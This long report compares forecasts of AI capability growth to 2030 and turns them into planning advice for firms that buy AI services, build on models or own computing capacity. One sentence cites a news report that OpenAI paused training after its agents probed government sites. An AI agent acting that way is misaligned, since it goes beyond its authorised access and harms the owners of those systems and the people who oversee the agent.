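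| Ord, early 2026 | Exponential growth in inputs cannot last | Reinforcement learning needs work that a computer can check | A new method could restart fast gains | Not part of his argument | Appreciable slowing from 2027 |
| Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | From hard limits to continued growth | From scarce to sufficient | From no major inventions to breakthroughs | Important only in the fastest scenario | By 2030, anything from 2025's abilities to superhuman AI |
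| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Growth continues unless revenue disappoints | Could become a bottleneck | No single assumption | Could make progress much faster | Slower, steady or faster progress by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Varies by panellist | Varies by panellist | Varies by panellist | Varies by panellist | Human-level AI in 2050 (experts' median, if it arrives before 2100) |

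### What each forecast depends on

Epoch AI assumes existing trends will continue unless it sees a clear reason for them to stop. If training compute keeps growing 4x to 5x a year, the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on chips and equipment worth around $200 billion. Epoch AI argues that developers could justify this spending if their revenue keeps tripling every year. It expects algorithms to improve as compute grows, because the most useful past inventions were general methods that let developers use more compute.

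This forecast depends most on training runs growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI expected the world's installed capacity to grow 2.3x a year, or about 64-fold in five years. In 2025, the largest training runs each used about 2.5% of that capacity while they were running. To grow 1,000-fold by 2030, a single run would need a much larger share, unless it also lasted longer:

**2.5% × 1,000 / 64 ≈ 39%**

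If capacity instead kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, the share would need to reach only about 10%. Edelman and Ho were less optimistic in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, because they expected investors to wait for returns before funding each expansion.

The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 version of its model estimated how long a time horizon such an AI would need, then projected when AI systems would reach it. The projection allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

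Kokotajlo and colleagues expect time-horizon doublings to speed up because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Nobody knows when the speed-up would begin or how strong it would be. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model because this one assumption can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33.

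In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons by adding two other methods. One of them uses coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals:

**months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))**

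Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, estimated an uplift of 2x in August, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The result changes considerably with other plausible values:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

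The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for the unusually strong Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo took the 1.04x uplift from a METR study and treats it as roughly a lower bound. METR thought the study's results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The other new method projects the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. Eli Lifland, another of the model's creators, had also seen results from the simple uplift formula before he chose his own parameters.

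Ord's forecast depends most on the assumption that developers won't find another method that improves models as cheaply as reinforcement learning did at first. In early 2026, he expected little slowing that year, because developers still had room to scale up reinforcement learning cheaply and could keep raising time horizons by spending more on inference. After that, he expected scaling to contribute substantially less to progress, perhaps half as much.

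Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. They show what happens to the length of software tasks if its doubling time changes in different ways. They start from a model that in 2025 could complete tasks of about 137 minutes half the time, when task length was doubling every seven months:

| Scenario | Assumed change | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
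| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays at seven months | About a month |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

A day in this table appears to mean 24 hours of work, since the paper converts about 25 hours of scientific work into one day. Two days would then be 48 hours, or six eight-hour working days.

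The acceleration scenario depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. The same abilities would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The AI Futures model is also sensitive to the assumed rate of acceleration.

Hobbs and colleagues compare AI with older technologies to show that its progress could slow or stall. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then their speed levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s as researchers exhausted what their existing methods could find. These examples show that rapid progress can end, but not when AI might reach a similar limit.

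The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers slower, steady and much faster progress plausible up to 2030. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* page, Hobbs and colleagues received input from the report's writing team, and their OECD scenarios contributed to its assessment, so the report is not an independent check on them. The Safety Report's case for continued progress depends most on scaling laws continuing to hold and on revenue growing enough to justify the investment.

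The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has no shared model, so its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends most on the definition. To count as AGI, an AI must:

- be commercially available;
- outperform 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they perform;
- cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

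An AI that met this standard in all but one occupation would not count. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

A median also doesn't show how widely experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

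### Which disagreements are real

The way a milestone is defined can alone move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Kokotajlo and colleagues cite, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. The two milestones are technically similar, so much of the difference probably came from the wording of the questions.

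The gap between 2028 for an automated coder and 2050 for AGI also comes partly from different definitions, because replacing programmers is much easier than outperforming professionals in every occupation. But the AI Futures forecasters expect the later milestones far sooner than the panel does. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts Lifland's median for an automated coder at mid-2030. In December 2025, he had estimated a 60% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, would arrive within three years of an automated coder.

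Together, these figures suggest roughly a 30% chance of superintelligence by mid-2033. The expert panel gives about a 20% chance of AGI, a lower level of ability, by 2039. The panel's definition of AGI also requires a commercial product at a limited price, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Some of the difference between the forecasts comes from their conditions. The AI Futures Project said in August that its dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. It acknowledged that it had been unclear about this, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming it all along. The panel's forecasts have no such condition, so they should also reflect the chance of regulation, war or a financial crisis.

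AI companies could also choose to slow development for reasons other than cost. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to control its pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). If such measures spread, even a forecast that is right about compute and algorithms could give dates that are too early.

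Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also differ from forecasts of how it will be used. Epoch AI expects AI to help scientists with desk-based research by 2030, but notes that nearly every drug approved by then will already have been in development in 2025. In the OECD's stall scenario, businesses keep finding new uses for AI even though the models barely improve, so a forecast that capability will slow does not imply that adoption will slow.

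Forecasters disagree about how much a compute slowdown would matter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* found that slower compute growth would add seven years to the time before AI can complete one-month tasks at 80% reliability. The AI Futures model also assumes that growth in compute and staff will slow over time. But when its creators lowered their projections for both in December 2025, the predicted date became only about one year later. Including the compute needed for experiments added about another year.

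These delays are not directly comparable because the two models assume different slowdowns and predict different milestones. The models also differ in what drives progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ties better algorithms to compute, whereas in most simulations of the AI Futures model, better software contributes most of the progress, and AI does an increasing share of the research that improves the software.

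Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo also thought that reinforcement learning had temporarily sped up progress and that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Their main difference is that Kokotajlo thinks AI could soon automate enough research to speed up progress again, while Ord's forecast does not assume this.

### Whether language models can reach human-level intelligence

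Some researchers think more compute for language models will never produce human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls such models "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, developers could keep every scaling trend going until 2030 and still not reach the later milestones in the AI Futures forecast.

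Hobbs and colleagues describe one argument for this view. Language models may work mainly by memorising their training data and filling in the gaps between examples, and their vast knowledge may hide weak reasoning. If so, they would stop improving on problems unlike those in the data. The models also learn little from experience after training and struggle with physical tasks in changing surroundings.

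Progress in the physical world has been slower. In the data that Hobbs and colleagues use, how long Tesla's software could drive without human intervention doubled about every 20 months, compared with every seven months for the length of software tasks that AI could complete. This supports the claim that gains in language and programming do not automatically carry over to other abilities.

But memorisation cannot easily explain all recent results. Hobbs and colleagues cite studies of models' internal workings, which found that models form new abstract concepts and use them to make predictions. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra resolved mathematical conjectures that had no known solution to memorise. Mathematics is a favourable case, so these successes are only limited evidence of how well models can do less structured work.

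Kokotajlo replies that AI has already overcome many supposed limits over the past decade. He takes two remaining ones seriously: models learn little after deployment, and they need far more data than people do. But he thinks larger versions of current systems might automate most AI research without solving either problem. Developers could, for example, regularly update a model with what its many deployed copies had learned. Automated researchers might then find the new designs that LeCun considers necessary.

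This reply works only if existing methods can automate research. If research requires the abilities AI lacks, AI cannot do the research needed to gain them. LeCun's objection is therefore a serious problem for forecasts of human-level AI, but a much smaller one for forecasts that AI will complete longer software tasks.

It hardly affects Epoch AI's forecast, which covers only tasks where models are already improving. Epoch AI says scaling trends cannot predict when general intelligence will arrive, because benchmarks leave out some difficult human abilities and nobody knows which of the remaining weaknesses more compute would fix.

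### How the forecasts had performed by late 2026

Most forecasts of technical performance were too slow, while *AI 2027* was too fast.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What had happened by late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) chance of AI reaching gold level at the mathematics olympiad | AI did so in July 2025 | Too slow |
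| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028 | By August, progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace | Somewhat too fast |
| Hobbs and colleagues, slow scenario | Software tasks of about 48 hours in mid-2030 | GPT-6 Astra reportedly completed tasks of about a working week | Probably too slow |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too slow |
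| Ord, early 2026 | Appreciable slowing from 2027 | No clear slowdown on general measures | Too early to judge |

The olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran the tournament. One unlikely event does not prove a forecaster wrong, but the panel's later predictions also look too slow. In spring 2026, its median expert expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the time horizon kept doubling every four to seven months after May, it would pass eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027.

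The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. On a scale where 10 is comparable to the rise of humans, experts' average forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, so most panellists seem to have treated the benchmark results as weak evidence about AI's wider effects.

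The panel's record is also harder to judge when a question depends on its members' future opinions. A panellist who expected AGI in 2040, but thought others on the panel would dispute it for ten years, should answer 2050. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report after a critic found an error in how it had presented such a question.

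The OECD's stall scenario assumes that AI progress on software plateaus at tasks about four hours long. Hobbs and colleagues based it on information up to October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had passed that level by the time they published in February 2026. Progress on software tasks could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

Epoch AI also underestimated progress in one area. In September 2025, it wrote that scaling had not yet brought much improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help. Within about a year, models were resolving open conjectures. This outcome is consistent with Epoch AI's caveats that its forecast was a minimum and that sudden advances were hard to predict.

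*AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress than has occurred, but it did not overestimate compute growth. Its *Compute Forecast* assumed that the world's compute would grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share 1.5x, so that company's compute would grow 3.4x a year. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year up to the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster, by an estimated 4x a year, because newer chips do more work per watt.

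The December 2025 forecast includes a delay of roughly five years, about two of which come from correcting problems in the original model. Its creators concluded that they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The model did not properly account for software improvements becoming harder to find, and it also contained a programming error.

The forecasters then reversed part of that change. Between December and April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, coding agents had improved faster than expected, and time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years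 to one.

The dates moved slightly earlier again in August, when the AI Futures Project calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would produce an automated coder in mid-2027. It also listed mistakes unrelated to pace. China had not combined its leading AI projects, though the scenario predicted it would, and American companies were less secure than the scenario assumed.

The forecasters have repeatedly revised their dates in response to evidence, and a few months of data can move those dates by more than a year. Their stated uncertainty is even larger than these shifts. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. In August, Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, gave a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

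In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for later ones. Anthropic's annual run rate rose about ninefold between November 2025 and October 2026, while OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled in a year. By this test, Anthropic's growth supports earlier dates, but OpenAI's falls between the two thresholds.

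## How businesses should plan

Forecasts that move by a year or more after a few months of new data are a weak basis for a fixed business plan. Paul Schoemaker's 1995 article *Scenario Planning* recommends working through several plausible futures to guard against overconfidence and tunnel vision. *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, a 1997 article by Hugh Courtney, Jane Kirkland and Patrick Viguerie, distinguishes no-regrets moves, which pay off in every scenario, from big bets, which pay off only in some. It also describes options, which are small investments that let a firm make a larger one later if things go well.

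A slowdown would affect three kinds of firm differently. Firms that buy AI services care mostly about the price of what AI can already do. Firms that build products on other companies' models also depend on what next year's models can do. Firms that own or finance computing capacity depend on how much customers will pay to rent it.

### Three scenarios

| | Growth continues | Compute slows, efficiency improves | Both slow |
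|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth per year | Compute 4x, efficiency 3x | Compute 2x, efficiency up to 3x | Compute 1.4x, efficiency 1.3x |
| Best available capability | Time horizon doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 5 to 8 months | Doubles about every 16 months |
| Price of today's capability | Falls about 5x a year | Falls 2x to 5x a year | Falls about 1.5x a year, or not at all |
| Access to capacity | Tight, with rationing at busy times | Depends on the cause of the slowdown | Depends on the cause of the slowdown |

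These figures are rough. In the middle scenario, the time horizon doubles about every five months if algorithms keep improving at their old pace, and about every eight months if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Prices depend more on efficiency than on growth in compute, so today's capability could keep getting cheaper while progress at the frontier slows. If chips and algorithms each improve only 1.3x a year, prices can fall by at most about 1.7x a year, and higher rents could cancel much of that.

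A firm's access to computing capacity depends on why compute growth slows. If chips or power run short, capacity stays scarce and expensive. If investors pull back because revenue disappoints, the data centres already under construction still open, so rental prices fall and capacity is easy to find, though some providers may fail. A firm should find out why growth has slowed before it signs a contract for capacity.

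| Decision | Growth continues | Compute slows, efficiency improves | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI where it is already cheaper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test new models on the firm's own cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove human bottlenecks around AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrate AI for work where it still costs too much | Yes | Usually | No |
| Build a product that needs a much better model | Yes | Later | No |
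| Train a small model for one task | Risky, as a new general model may overtake it | Often | Yes |
| Sign a long contract for capacity | If demand keeps outrunning supply | If chips or power are scarce | If chips or power are scarce |

### What buyers have gained so far

Most firms have yet to turn AI into higher profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people. They came from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. While 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to it. That 37% was about the same as in 2025, although the share of large organisations using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%.

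About 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of their company's EBIT to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This doesn't prove that redesign raises profits. The group had only 92 people, they judged their own results, and successful firms may have more money for redesign. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of change.

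*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) offers better evidence of why the gains shrink. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more sets of code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

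The likely reason is that people still have to review code and manage releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the standard formula with equal weights, ten times as much code would raise output by only 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. A firm in this position gains little from a better model until its people can review work faster, so it would also lose little if AI progress slowed.

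The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and its figures may not apply to other kinds of work. It also compares developers who chose to adopt AI with others, although Demirer and colleagues found no difference in the two groups' earlier trends.

Managers also tend to expect change too soon. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. Budgeting for savings from staff cuts within a year is risky in every scenario.

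### When AI becomes cheaper than people

Suppose a firm pays $40 to handle a case by hand, and AI can do it to the required quality for $100. If AI's price falls by a constant factor each year, the wait until it is cheaper is:

**months = 12 × ln(AI cost / cost by hand) / ln(yearly fall in price)**

Part of AI's cost may be the time people spend checking its work, which doesn't fall with the price of models. The last column assumes that $20 of the $100 pays for checking:

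| Fall in the price of AI | AI is cheaper after | With $20 of human checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 7 months | 10 months |
| 1.5x a year | 27 months | 41 months |
| None | Never | Never |

If checking cost $40 or more, AI would never be cheaper, no matter how far model prices fell. Some firms therefore gain more from faster checking than from a cheaper model.

A firm's prices fall 5x a year only if it keeps switching models. If it stayed with one model and the price fell 7% a year, as in Zhu's index, it would wait more than 12 years.

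### Paying for integration before AI is cheaper

Connecting AI to a firm's records and procedures costs money before it saves any. Suppose the same firm handles 10,000 cases a year, and integration costs $300,000. The firm will use the system for the next four years, but only once AI is cheaper than people. It discounts future money at 10% a year:

| Fall in the price of AI | Value today of four years' savings | Result if the firm integrates today |
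|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | $887,000 | $587,000 gain |
| 1.5x a year | $143,000 | $157,000 loss |
| None | $0 | $300,000 loss |

If the firm considers all three equally likely, integrating today has an expected gain of $43,000. Integrating today breaks even if prices fall about 1.7x (41%) a year. That is close to the 40% annual fall Zhu found across the market, so the decision depends heavily on which price trend applies to the firm.

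*Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, explains that if a firm can postpone an investment but can't get its money back afterwards, waiting has a value of its own, so a positive expected gain is not enough to justify paying today. Economists call such a choice a real option.

Suppose the firm waits a year, can then tell which price trend it faces, and integrates only if prices fell 5x. Waiting costs it $44,000 in savings in that case but avoids a loss in the other two cases. Overall, waiting raises the expected gain from $43,000 to $190,000. Integrating today would be better only if the firm were at least 93% sure of the 5x fall, with the other two cases equally likely.

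Waiting is less attractive if integration takes time. With a six-month integration, a firm that waits a year saves nothing until month 18, and the expected gain from waiting drops to $151,000. The firm should then pay today if it is more than about 63% sure of the fast fall. This threshold would be even lower if competitors learned by using AI earlier.

By committing in stages, the firm can reduce the delay without risking the full $300,000. It might clean its data and collect test cases now, then decide on the rest in a year. If this work removed the six-month delay, it would save about another $116,000 in the fast case. With a one-in-three chance of that case, the firm could spend up to $39,000 extra on preparation, even if the work had no other use.

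Investing in stages protects a firm only if it is willing to stop. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal's 2004 article *What Is Not a Real Option* warns that firms often keep projects alive by finding new goals for them. The firm in the example should therefore decide in advance what would make it continue or stop. After six months, AI would cost about $45 a case if prices were falling by a factor of 5 a year, and $82 if they were falling by a factor of 1.5. A cost near $45 is a reason to start the next stage, and a cost above $80 is a reason to stop.

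### Building products on other companies' models

A firm that sells a product built on someone else's model often sets its price in the hope that the model will get cheaper. Suppose it charges $30 for a task that costs it $40, and sells 100,000 tasks a year. If model prices fall 5x a year, the firm stops losing money on each task after two months, by which time it has lost $85,000. If they fall 1.5x a year, this takes almost nine months and the firm loses $338,000. If prices stay flat, it loses $1 million every year. Charging customers by usage, or reserving the right to raise prices, limits this risk.

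Faster progress can hurt these firms, because the next general model may do what their product does. Slower progress gives a specialised product more time to earn back its cost, but one that depends on a future, better model may never work well enough to sell.

Customers can also build their own replacements with the coding agents they already have. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature for this reason. This threat would remain even if models stopped improving. Products are safer if they include something an agent can't easily reproduce, such as exclusive data or a licence to operate.

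Being able to change supplier is useful in all three scenarios. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Only customers whose products also worked with OpenAI's models could benefit quickly.

To be able to switch AI suppliers, a firm needs a set of real cases with known good answers, so that it can test another model in days. It should also avoid relying on features that only one supplier offers, and send some of its regular work to a second supplier. These steps take extra testing, and the firm may have to give up some useful features. They give only partial protection in a general shortage, when every supplier may be short of chips at once.

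### Long contracts and short ones

A long contract can fix the price, guarantee access, or both. For AI services, fixing the price is usually a mistake. If prices fall 1.5x a year, the average price over three years is 58% of today's, so a three-year fixed-price contract saves money only if the discount off today's price is more than 42%. If prices fall 5x a year, the discount must be more than 79%. A firm that wants guaranteed access can instead commit to spending a total amount across any of the supplier's models, at the prices in effect when it uses them.

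Prices for rented chips, however, can rise. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Oracle renewed expiring capacity at a 20% premium and that CoreWeave was largely sold out through 2027. A firm that needs a lot of capacity in 2027 may therefore have to commit early, even if it expects prices to fall later.

SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) reports that a machine with eight H100s in north-west China was on offer for 87,000 yuan a month with a minimum lease of one year. In August, contracts there for four to five years had cost 75,000 to 76,000 yuan a month. SMM warns that the terms differ, but the gap of about 15% gives a rough idea of how much more a shorter lease costs.

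Suppose a firm can rent such a machine for four years at 76,000 yuan a month, or for one year at a time, starting at 87,000:

- If rents fall about 9% a year, both choices cost the same.
- If rents fall by a third each year, one-year leases cost 31% less.
- If rents rise 10% a year, one-year leases cost 33% more.
- If rents stay flat, the long contract is cheaper only if the firm needs the machine for at least three and a half years.

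A sensible compromise is to cover the demand a firm is sure of with long contracts and the rest with short ones. Buying too much can be worse than buying too little. According to Axios, Dario Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against overbuying compute, and that Anthropic could go bankrupt if demand fell short of what it had bought.

A long contract also depends on the supplier surviving. Martina Raveni, an analyst at GlobalData, warns in IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) that if lenders pull back, neoclouds may not deliver capacity they have already sold. The research firm Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, according to Sözcü's *Yapay zeka balonunda büyük temizlik*. Customers should avoid large prepayments to neoclouds and make sure their contracts let them leave if capacity arrives late.

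### How quickly chips lose value

Chip owners face the opposite risk from renters. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data in which short-term rents for H100s fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or roughly a third a year. Rents then recovered, and *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports a rise from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September 2026.

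Companies commonly assume in their accounts that a chip loses a sixth of its original value each year. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, found that 2026 rents were 9% to 143% higher than this schedule implies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But rents are this high because of a shortage, and an owner needs them to stay high for years.

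The table gives the first year's rent that would repay $100 of chips, leaving out running costs:

| Assumption | Rent needed in the first year |
|---|---|
| Steady rent for six years, 8% return | $22 |
| Steady rent for six years, 10% return | $23 |
| Steady rent for four years, 8% return | $30 |
| Rent falls by a third each year for six years, 8% return | $44 |

An owner that charged $22, expecting steady rents, would recover only $49 of the $100 in today's money if rents then fell by a third each year. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* describes new concern about AI loans after the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2026. In the $100 example, adding two percentage points to the interest rate matters far less than how long the chips keep earning. Higher rates are more dangerous for a company that has to refinance its debt and may not find a lender.

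A research note summarised in CFi.CN's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026) calculates that a neocloud project's return falls below its cost of capital if it opens a quarter late or if its chips last less than five years. For capacity rented out without long contracts, a fall of more than 15% in the price of compute has the same effect. Long contracts make income steadier and borrowing cheaper, but they lower the return.

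Owners can also make their commitments in stages. Feeley expects sites with working power connections to keep their value better than chips. A developer could therefore secure the site and power first, then buy chips in batches as customers sign. Lenders are safer if customers' contracts last at least as long as the debt.

### Signs that should change a plan

UBS has published its own list of warning signs. According to Asianet Newsable, the bank would see a turning point in AI investment approaching if:

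- revenue growth at AI developers slowed meaningfully;
- customers used less of the cloud companies' capacity;
- falling AI costs failed to create enough extra use to fill new capacity.

UBS would also reconsider its capex forecasts if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for compute, if larger investments stopped bringing matching gains in capability, or if worsening financial conditions made hyperscalers less willing to invest.

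UBS has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells investments, and its *Latest developments point to a more mixed near-term outlook for AI* (2025), a note marked as marketing, refers to "our AI portfolios". UBS advises investors to keep money in AI but avoid too much concentration, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027*. UBS's list of warning signs contains no numbers, so it is hard to tell when one has appeared. The list is also written for investors rather than for firms that buy AI services, which would benefit from more efficient algorithms even though these could hurt chip owners.

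Continuum Economics' *AI Boom and Bust?* also treats revenue growth at AI developers as the main sign to watch, and reported no dramatic slowing in it. Capex in dollars is a poorer guide because memory prices are rising. UBS attributes about 90% of the increase in AI capex between 2025 and 2027 to spending on memory.

Firms should also be careful when interpreting GPU rental prices. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals but were advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Reports from November also conflict. United Daily News quotes the head of a trading platform as saying that rents were dropping sharply, as neoclouds tried to resell capacity they could no longer rent to Chinese customers. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows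 prices for two of Nvidia's newer chips moving in opposite directions in the same week. A firm should track prices from one series of completed deals over several months.

The readings below are rules of thumb. The 1.7x and 9% figures come from the examples above, so each firm should recalculate them with its own costs. Revenue growth of 2x a year is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI would need if they alone had to pay for the capex that UBS expects. The 83% figure is for a provider like Oracle, which had 97.9% of its AI chips in use. A drop to 83% would reduce its income by the same amount as a 15% fall in rents.

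| Indicator | Reading that should change a plan | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own AI cost per case, including checking | Falls less than 1.7x in a year | Buyers postpone integration where AI still costs too much |
| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises less than 7 points in a year, half the recent pace | Product builders drop plans that need a much better model |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold | Grows less than 2x in a year | All firms plan mainly for slower compute growth |
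| Combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | Grows less than 2x in a year | Owners and lenders add capacity only for customers who have signed |
| Rent for one type of chip in completed deals | Falls more than 9% in a year | Renters choose shorter contracts |
| Share of a provider's chips in use | Falls below about 83% | Owners stop ordering chips, and renters renegotiate |
| Delivery of capacity under contract | Runs a quarter late | Customers move work to a second supplier |
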